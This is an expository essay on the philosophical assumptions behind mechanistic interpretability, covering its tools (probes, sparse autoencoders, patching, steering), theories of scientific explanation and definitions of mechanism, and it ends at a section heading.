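# Explanation, causation and understanding in mechanistic interpretability: the philosophical assumptions

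## How researchers look inside a neural network, and what they claim to find

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the parts and processes inside it that produce that behaviour. The more usual way to assess an AI system is to give it inputs and grade its outputs. But two networks can give the same answers on a test even if one uses a rule that holds generally and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internal states or components and supports causal claims by changing them and recording what follows.

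A typical finding has the form "these parts are the mechanism by which the model does this". Such a claim depends on assumptions about what explanations, mechanisms, causes, algorithms and representations are, even though it reads like a plain experimental report, and philosophers disagree about all five.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple operations. Its input is a list of numbers, which may encode an image or text. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to each sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results go into the next layer, and so on until the last layer gives the output. The numbers that a layer computes for an input are called activations, and a neuron is a single position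 in that list of numbers. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations vary with the input.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and running again. Most current language models are transformers, a design that keeps one list of numbers for each token of the text and adds something to that list at every layer. If h is a token's list when it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

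h′ = h + attention, and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

In the attention step, several attention heads work side by side to move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns shares that add up to one to the tokens read so far, mixes information from those tokens in these proportions, and adds the result to the current token's list. At the word "it", for example, a head might give the noun that "it" stands for a share close to one. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each token's list separately. Because every component adds its part to a running total, researchers can examine what one head contributed and change that contribution alone.

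Engineers choose a network's design, its training data and a rule for correcting errors, but they don't choose its weights. The weights start out random, and the network is trained to predict the next token in text from a very large collection. A procedure called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes that change. After a huge number of repetitions, the network predicts well. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Engineers understand the code and teach it to students, but none of its lines contains a rule for telling a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,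 express the difference by calling networks grown, not built. A programmer can usually say what a part of an ordinary program is for, because somebody wrote it for that purpose, but a trained network comes with no record of what its parts are for.

### The main tools, on one example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have stored the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so the researchers had to look at the activations to find out which it was.

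A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. For the Dallas sentence, one could collect activations from thousands of sentences, label each sentence by whether it concerns a place in Texas, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Its accuracy on new sentences indicates whether the activations carry that information.

With a probe, the researcher must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that need. It is a second network that takes in activations and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, where a direction is a fixed pattern of activations that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. In symbols,

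h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where the φs are the directions and the αs are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any one input. The strengths are what the researcher gets out. To find out what a direction tracks, the researcher reads the texts on which it is strong and gives it a label, such as "Texas". The word "feature" can mean either the property or the direction that tracks it; in the Dallas study the features are on the side of the network, like the directions. The reason for this detour is that single neurons are hard to read, since most of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Theirs had 30 million features.

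The remaining experimental tools are interventions, in which the researcher sets part of the network to a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. The researcher then measures how much the behaviour changes. Lindsey and colleagues went further and set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. When they did this to the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened and the model named other state capitals. Doing the same to a group that promotes naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

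Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. The researcher first runs the model on the sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Dallas sentence for comparison, and finally runs the Dallas sentence again with one component set to its saved Oakland value. If the answer shifts from Austin towards Sacramento, the component carries information that the model uses in answering. Repeating this for many components gives each a score.

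Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations, at a chosen strength, to change the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to both patching and steering with the Dallas sentence. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features that they had found with the Oakland sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers use such results to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they credit with producing a given behaviour. They usually draw it as a diagram with arrows. For the Dallas sentence, one arrow runs from Dallas to Texas, and others run from Texas and from "capital" towards "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes the two steps and also uses a shortcut alongside them.

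### Complete knowledge without understanding

Researchers who have a network's files have more access to it than most scientists have to what they study. They know every weight exactly, can compute every activation on any input, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can measure and move each atom at will, yet they write that understanding of the networks remains elusive. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) says that in one obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and operations account for everything it does. But these facts do not give people a grasp of the principles behind the network's behaviour.

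Lillicrap and Kording had made the same complaint in 2019. They had a complete description of trained networks, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the processing worked. They attributed this to the difficulty of compressing what a network has learned into a short description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that recognises objects has to store many particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and no short formula yields such facts. They recommended studying networks' designs and training rules, which are short, rather than the weights that training produces.

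Their argument is strongest against a complete account of everything a network can do. It is weaker against an account of one behaviour, because most of the stored facts do not matter for that behaviour. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes the middle position that nothing guarantees a satisfying description of a given network, but that it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. A short description does not necessarily aid understanding, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed computer file is smaller than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They think the whole field depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that succeed on new cases.

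In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. In these terms, researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation and mostly want to find its algorithm. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out a language model as a giant formula, but that the formula alone would explain nothing about how the model behaves in a particular context.

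Better tools have narrowed the gap since 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed one narrow language task in the small model GPT-2 to 26 attention heads, though they still reported gaps in their understanding. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the remaining work is experimental, but more measurement will not be enough by itself, because researchers already have access to all the low-level facts. They also have to decide which facts to leave out and in what terms to describe the rest, and that requires a view of what an explanation is.

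### Seven assumptions in one claim

A well-known example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it, with no change to its weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer has added to each token's list some information about the token before it, so the list at "sat" includes information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head gives most of its share to "sat", because the list there matches "cat", and this raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The paper argues that such heads may be the main mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers generally. It describes its evidence as strong for small models that have attention heads and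 no MLPs, but mainly correlational for large ones. The term "induction head" has since become common, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) introduces induction heads simply as a previously identified mechanism in two-layer transformers.

Researchers rarely state the assumptions behind such a claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to justify its causal conclusions. Two coders then found no such section in 30 further records. The audit cannot establish how common the omission is across full papers, because the samples are small, Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers deliberately, and the coders of the other 30 worked from abstracts and publication details. The audit also covers only assumptions about causal inference. The claim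 that induction heads are the mechanism by which a model does in-context learning rests on at least seven assumptions, and only some of them concern causes.

1. An account of parts and what they do is the right kind of explanation. Asked why a model continues patterns, one could also point to the repetitive text in its training data, or to the fact that training favours good predictions. The claim further supposes a definite phenomenon, meaning a behaviour described precisely enough that an explanation can be wrong about it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly ties every mechanistic explanation to a behaviour and a set of examples.

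2. The heads form a mechanism. On a common definition, a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A list of heads that matter to the output does not yet describe any organisation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

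3. The experiments show causes. When researchers patch a head and the output changes, they conclude that the head helps to produce the behaviour in normal operation. Lin and Liu point out that this inference requires, among other things, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different causal quantities in different papers, which makes their results hard to compare.

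4. The network carries out the algorithm that the researchers name. "Find the earlier occurrence of this token and copy what came after it" is a procedure in English, whereas the heads multiply and add numbers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates the search for the responsible components from the later step of giving them an interpretation that humans can read. A researcher can get the components right and the interpretation wrong. Geiger and colleagues warn of "just-so" stories with no connection to the network's internal workings.

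5. No other account does equally well. The word "the" in "the mechanism" rules out a different set of heads, or a different algorithm for the same heads, that would pass every test the researchers ran. A good score for one candidate leaves open how many others would score as high.

6. The internal states represent what the researchers say they represent. To describe a head as matching "cat" with "cat", or a direction as the "Texas" feature, is to say what a pattern of numbers is about. The label comes from a person who looked at examples, and the network might use the same pattern for something broader, narrower or quite different.

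7. Whoever grasps the account understands the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a view from the philosophy of science on which a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Yet someone could follow every step of the induction-head story and still be unable to predict what a large model will do with a pattern less regular than a repeated phrase.

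## Which kinds of explanation interpretability relies on

Researchers who call a set of attention heads the mechanism of a behaviour assume that the right kind of explanation describes parts and what they do. Philosophers of science disagree about which kind is right. Overton's *Explanation in Science* lists nine accounts that seem incompatible. Six of them are relevant to neural networks, and they give different answers to the question of why Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

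### Six answers to one question

The modern debate began with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with its most influential statement. In 1948 Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one general law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. "Everyone on this school board is bald" may also be true, but only by coincidence, so it does not explain why any member is bald.

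Sylvain Bromberger's example of a flagpole shows the main difficulty. The length of the shadow follows from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines:

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle of the sun).

Deducing the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height explains the shadow. The same formula also lets us deduce the height from the shadow, but we don't think the shadow explains why the pole is that tall.

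The model's output for the Dallas sentence is easy to deduce. Anyone with the weights can compute it step by step, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of this computation is a formal proof that the input gives that output. However, the proof's premises are the weights of one network, which are not laws. A suitable law would have to be something like "every language model above a certain size completes common geographical facts correctly". Even if somebody established that, we would still not know how the model does it. The flagpole problem also applies here. One may be able to deduce from the activations in a late layer that the text mentioned Dallas, but those activations do not explain why the text mentioned it.

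Wesley Salmon tried probability instead of deduction. In the simplest version of his statistical relevance account, X helps to explain Y if

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y),

that is, if knowing X changes the probability of Y. His standard case is a man who takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. One can deduce this from a law about the pills, but they make no difference to a man's chances, so they explain nothing. The trouble is that many things change together without one explaining the other. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, because hot weather brings people to the beach. On this account the answer to the Dallas question is that "Austin" is likelier after texts that mention Dallas. A probe that finds Texas in the activations supplies the same sort of answer about the inside of the network, and it leaves open whether the model makes any use of what the probe found.

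Salmon came to think that a correlation explains nothing until we know the causes behind it. In 1984 he argued that to explain an event is to trace the processes and interactions that led to it, as when a cue ball hits another ball and sends it into a pocket. But the cue ball also leaves chalk on the other ball, which is part of the process even though it has no effect on where the ball goes. For the Dallas sentence, an explanation of Salmon's kind would trace the route from "Dallas" through the Texas features to "Austin". Separating relevant contributions from irrelevant ones like the chalk is a severe problem here, because nearly every component of a transformer adds something to the running total, and tracing all of it would reproduce the whole computation.

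James Woodward's 2003 account handles both the chalk and the flagpole. He argued that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Wiping off the chalk would not have changed the ball's path. A taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the lamp would not have changed the pole. The account also covers chance events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, a cat dies after someone introduces a radioactive source. The source helps to explain the death, even though decay is random, because the cat would have lived without it. In the Dallas case, the explanation is that the model would have said "Sacramento" if the California features had been active in place of the Texas ones. Critics object that Woodward uses causal notions to say which changes count,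 so he does not reduce causation to anything simpler. The account also admits many factors as explanatory, including the network's rescaling steps, because deleting them would have changed the answer too.

Philip Kitcher held that to explain facts is to unify them, by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's mechanics is the usual example, since it covers planets, tides and falling apples. In the state-capital example, the explanation would be the pattern "find the state, then find its capital", which also yields "Sacramento" for Oakland, whereas a stored answer covers only one sentence. Kitcher's account also has trouble with the direction of explanation. He argued that deriving heights from shadows belongs to a less unified set of arguments than deriving shadows from heights. But Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the planets' past positions from future ones with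 as few patterns of argument as the reverse, even though the future does not explain the past.

Bas van Fraassen argued that "why P?" is usually short for "why P rather than Q?", and that context determines both the alternatives and what counts as a relevant answer. Peter Lipton added that a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. For example, few people with syphilis develop paresis, a late complication of the disease, so syphilis seems a poor explanation of why Jones has paresis. But if Smith never had syphilis, it explains well why Jones rather than Smith has paresis.

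The Dallas question also splits into separate contrastive questions. The Texas features explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not why it said "Austin" rather than "Houston", which is also in Texas. Explaining the second contrast requires the features that promote naming a capital. An activation-patching experiment that uses the Oakland sentence addresses only the contrast with Sacramento, so a researcher who reports it as the explanation of "Austin" claims too much.

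Kitcher and Salmon objected to van Fraassen that, without limits on the standard of relevance, anything could explain anything. In Lipton's version, it is often unclear what would count as a counterpart when P and Q are very different events. But dependence on context need not make explanation subjective. Writing "rather than Sacramento" into the question removes much of that dependence. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, reserve the label "thoroughly pragmatic" for theories on which some dependence remains even after the context is spelled out.

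### A four-part definition for the field

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which have to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network, not the surrounding software that picks tokens, calls other programs or runs the network many times. Reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, therefore doesn't provide a model-level explanation of its answer.

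An explanation is causal-mechanistic if it goes step by step from cause to effect and leaves no unexplained gaps. "The rod got longer because its atoms vibrated more strongly and so moved further apart on average" qualifies, but "the rod got longer because metals expand when heated" does not, because it cites a law instead of giving the steps. The requirement also excludes correlations and appeals to purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". An explanation is falsifiable if it yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

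"Ontic", the hardest of the four terms, describes an explanation made of real things. An epistemic explanation only has to make the phenomenon understandable or predictable, and may use convenient fictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* places Hempel on the epistemic side, because his theory deals only with logical form and requires no physical connection between the facts. It places Salmon on the ontic side, because he thought real processes were necessary for understanding why an explanation works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that "the aether" pushed a bottle into it. This explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, but it isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist.

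The definition separates this field from its neighbours, but it does not pick out good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a complete record of the computation on the Dallas sentence meets all four conditions, yet such a record helps nobody. They also expect that some methods the definition excludes, such as reading chains of thought, could be useful in practice.

### Which conditions a critic can reject

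The model-level condition is the easiest to give up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field settled on models by historical accident, and they concede that people deal with systems, which may contain several models and many runs of each. If an agent's behaviour comes from a loop of searching, writing notes and rereading them, the notes may be part of the cause.

The demand for a chain without gaps is too strict, because taken literally it disqualifies the accounts of Wang et al. and Lindsey et al., who acknowledge gaps in their circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are more lenient in practice, and give partial credit to a method that explains one part of a network and could contribute to a full account.

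The ontic condition attracts the deepest disagreement, and its wording is unsettled. In their first paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require "real, physical entities", yet they also describe neural networks as abstract mathematical objects. In their second, they require only real entities within the model. To explain how anyone could know that a feature is real, they adapt Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that networks predict new cases so well that their internal states must correspond to things in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's account predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a miracle if the account were far from what the network does.

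Few accounts predict the activations at every layer, so the argument covers few of the features that researchers have named. It also faces an old objection, which the aether illustrates. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether because theories that assumed it made successful predictions, some of them surprising.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against a related assumption, that a network has one true division into parts. A sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the settings a researcher chooses, and there is no principled way to decide which set is right. Many researchers regard this as a defect of the method. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge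 a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, features can be real even though no single set of them is privileged.

Critics have less reason to reject falsifiability than the other conditions, but it does not favour mechanistic explanations, because claims about training or general laws can be just as easy to refute.

### Explanations without a circuit

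Some researchers might go further than the definition and hold that only causal-mechanistic accounts explain anything. One test of this view is whether another kind of account can answer questions that a circuit leaves unanswered.

One such question is why the model has the Dallas circuit at all. The circuit shows how the model gets to "Austin", but not why training produced a two-step route as well as a shortcut. The answer has to come from the training text and the order in which gradient descent changed the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares the role of training to that of evolution in biology, where an organ makes little sense apart from the process that produced it. An explanation by training history is still causal, but the causes need not lie inside the finished network. However, a large model's history consists of a vast number of tiny changes,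 so in practice researchers can only sketch it.

Explanations by optimality leave out the history too. Suppose a network learns to sort images into classes. Late in training, its last-layer activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and these averages end up equally far from one another. The explanation is that this arrangement minimizes the training loss, provided that training uses a standard measure of error and also slightly shrinks the weights. This explanation doesn't depend on the path the network took, just as one can explain why a marble lies at the bottom of a bowl without knowing where it was dropped. A circuit for one trained network could describe the arrangement but would not show that it had to come out that way.

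Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify one well-known account of this type as non-ontic. It concerns why some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. In 2023 Varma and colleagues proposed that networks switch to the rule because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, and training penalises large weights. Efficiency is not a part of the network, but even if the account is therefore not an explanation, it can be used much like one. Varma and colleagues used it to predict that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if they continued training it on too few examples, and it did.

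A third kind of explanation appeals to function, as in the claim that a certain attention head is there to copy names. Nobody designed the head, but training can play the role of natural selection if gradient descent strengthened the head because copying names reduced the error. A functional explanation also provides a standard of failure, so that a head that copies the wrong name has malfunctioned, whereas a circuit diagram describes correct and incorrect runs equally well. Evidence for a function has to come from the training history, because a component can have effects that training never favoured.

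General laws of learning cover many networks at once. The best-known are the scaling laws, according to which a model's error on new data falls as a power of its size, of the amount of training data and of the computation spent. In the case of size,

error ∝ (number of weights)^(−a), with a > 0.

These laws predict well, but nobody can yet derive the exponent a for realistic networks, so they may be closer to facts that need explaining than to explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likens them to Kepler's laws, which astronomers used long before anyone could explain why they held.

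A different regularity comes with more of its explanation. Imagine the error as a landscape over the weights, and let λ be its curvature in the steepest-sided direction. When researchers train a network with all its examples at every step and a fixed step size η, λ tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Part of the reason is simple. In a bowl of curvature λ, at distance x from the bottom, the slope is λx, so one step takes the network to

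x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and the network overshoots the bottom by more each time. In a real network, the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings λ down again. Researchers still do not know why λ rises in realistic networks. This explanation applies to networks of many designs and does not involve circuits.

Laws are also better at explaining why different networks agree. Two image generators with different designs can produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. A circuit for each generator would explain its picture, but the match between the pictures would look like a coincidence. An explanation of the match has to cite something the designs share, such as a bias towards local structure in images.

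However, none of the laws comes close to explaining "Austin". The same paper concedes that a mathematical theory of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and expects the theory to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. So the strong claim holds only if "explain" just means "show how the finished network does it". Woodward's account can accommodate most of the rivals, since the model would have acquired a different circuit if the training text had been different, and λ would have settled at a different value if the step size had been different.

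### Precision, metrics and prior concepts

Even within the mechanistic approach, researchers make choices that the network does not determine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add, following Nora Belrose, that one also needs a metric for precision. For example, ablating a component might leave "Austin" as the most likely next word but lower its probability from 80 to 50 per cent. The ablation would then have no effect as measured by the top prediction, but a large effect as measured by that word's probability.

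Philosophers call an explanation value-laden when the standards for judging it depend on what people want it for. Somebody who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than somebody who wants to adjust its tone. Once the metric and the required precision are fixed, an experiment determines whether an explanation meets them, so the result is not a matter of taste.

Explanations are also theory-laden, meaning that they depend on the researcher's concepts and assumptions. This is true even of sparse autoencoders, which find features without being given a list of them. Researchers who use one assume that the network encodes features as directions that add up, and that only a few are active at a time. Those who use popular variants that keep only the strongest directions, or discard those below a threshold, also assume that weak features are rarely important. If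 the network relies on a feature that is usually weak, these variants will tend to miss it, and their output won't show that anything is missing.

Interpretability methods cannot avoid making assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can, in general, separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about the data's structure. Some assumptions are better than others, and researchers can test some of them. But assumptions also make the ontic condition harder to meet, because a list of features reflects the tool as well as the network.

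### Scoring explanations by their virtues

Two research teams analysed how networks learn the same algebraic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both accounts appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed their explanatory virtues framework for cases like this. It collects the properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true, drawing on Bayesian probability, Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's laws.

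They give most of the virtues a formula. If E is an explanation and x₁, x₂, … are the observations, then its co-explanation is

log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) ÷ ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ].

This measures how much better E predicts the observations together than one by one. A higher score is not always better, because an explanation that already predicts each observation with certainty gains nothing from taking them together and scores zero.

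An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance

log P(x₁, x₂, … | E) − complexity of E.

This is meant to catch accounts that survive by adding an exception whenever a prediction fails. The table gives their verdict on sparse autoencoders.

| Virtue | How sparse autoencoders do, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A main criterion: researchers check how closely the sum of directions reproduces the activations, or how well the model works when the sum replaces them |
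| Simplicity | Also a main criterion, but researchers usually just count the active directions |
| Falsifiability, success on new data | Valued, as in most of machine learning |
| Co-explanation | Some, because one set of directions has to serve every activation at a layer |
| Hard to vary | Doubtful: some directions barely affect the model's output, and researchers can enlarge the set without much justification |

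The choice between two reasonable notions of simplicity changes which features a researcher reports. Ayonrinde and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe the activations, rather than by the number of active directions. This gave them a principled way to choose how many directions to learn and made unwanted splitting of features less of a problem.

In the same assessment, circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification and links to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved. The verdicts are the judgement of two people, and it is disputed whether simplicity or unification is a sign of truth. In their discussion of simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that conspiracy theories are often very good at connecting scattered facts.

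### What would survive without the mechanistic view

Interpretability research presupposes a contested notion of explanation, but mostly in how researchers describe their results. The experiments themselves presuppose much less. For example, when researchers replace the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California ones, the model answers "Sacramento". Woodward would count this result as explanatory because it shows what happens under a change, and Lipton would too, once the contrast with Sacramento is explicit. A strict follower of Hempel would ask for a law and call the result a description, but could still accept it. On any of these views, a proposed circuit is wrong if it implies that an ablation will change the answer and the answer stays the same.

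A critic who dropped the mechanistic notion of explanation could also keep the accuracy of probes, the scaling laws and findings about training. They could no longer assume that a circuit is a deeper explanation than these. They also couldn't say that the Texas features explain the answer because they are real parts of the model, unless they could say what makes something a part.

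## What makes part of a network a mechanism

An influential definition from biology, given in Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the other cell and change that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The organisation includes how close the cells are and the order of the steps.

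Machamer and colleagues insist on activities because they think the word "cause" is too general to explain much. Penicillin cures pneumonia by doing something, and an explanation has to specify what it does. If a diagram shows A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can name that activity with a verb, the explanation has a gap. The same test applies to the arrows in a circuit diagram.

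In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In 1996, Stuart Glennan had defined mechanisms as having parts that interact "according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues objected that biology has few such laws. For example, no such law describes how proteins bind to stretches of DNA. Glennan later proposed a minimal account without laws, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it.

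These definitions have a lot in common. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, describes a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon. But their differences affect what counts as a mechanism in a network. Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to work in the same way always or for the most part, whereas Glennan's minimal account allows one that operates only once. A set of components that produced a single odd answer could be a mechanism for Glennan but not for Machamer and colleagues. Bechtel and Abrahamsen require a function, which is harder to establish for a network that nobody designed part by part.

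All of them require organisation, which distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with an example based on William Wimsatt's work. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two equal grains makes no difference, whereas a clock stops working if its parts are swapped around. A bare list of important attention heads omits their organisation, so it describes a network as if it were a sandpile.

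A mechanism also answers only one kind of "why" question. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) point out that if a balloon pops when heated with a hair dryer, the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why it popped. The law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Explaining that requires describing the molecules. Siegel and Craver call an explanation by earlier causes etiological and an explanation by parts constitutive. Similarly, the rule "the model names the capital of whatever state the text mentions" helps explain one answer, but explaining why the rule holds requires looking inside the model.

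### What interpretability researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Interpretability researchers did not take the word from this philosophical debate. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts that he and others at OpenAI began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's decision. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four current uses of the word:

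- In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic if it explains a network through causal mechanisms in its internal states.
- In the broad technical use, any study of a network's weights or activations qualifies, including a probe that only finds a correlation.
- In the narrow cultural use, "mechanistic" describes work by a particular community, which grew up largely among people worried about AI safety.
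- In the broad cultural use, it covers all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

The two cultural uses don't describe a network. The narrow technical use is closest to the philosophers' sense, though not identical to it. In the theory of causal models, a causal mechanism is a function that determines the values of some variables from the values of others, and it need not have parts. A formula that gives a network's output from a single activation could be a causal mechanism in this sense, whereas Machamer and colleagues would ask which entities are at work and how they are organised. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the standard account of induction heads would not meet this definition, because the account covers only part of the path.

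Two philosophical papers argue that the field nevertheless looks for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, or should. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the part of the network responsible for each (localisation), and where possible rebuilding the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Their practical reason is safety. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this mistake, but researchers could easily explain it once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

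Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues grouped the neurons of its early layers by what they respond to, then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. They found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, yet a few sentences describe its algorithm. One of the researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match this description, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

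In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza applies the definition to networks more directly. An image classifier has entities, such as neurons and filters, and activities, such as sliding a filter across the image or discarding negative values. It starts from an image, goes through the same stages each time, and finishes with a probability for each class. Rabiza also counts the procedure that corrects the weights during training as an activity. But that procedure is part of the network's history, which belongs in what Siegel and Craver call an etiological explanation. It is not part of the mechanism by which the trained network classifies an image.

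Neither paper shows that a given circuit is a mechanism. Every network of this design has neurons and filters, so Rabiza's match holds even for a network with random weights that classifies nothing. The curve circuit is better evidence, but it comes from the early layers of an image model, where researchers can see what each neuron responds to.

### When a component belongs to a mechanism

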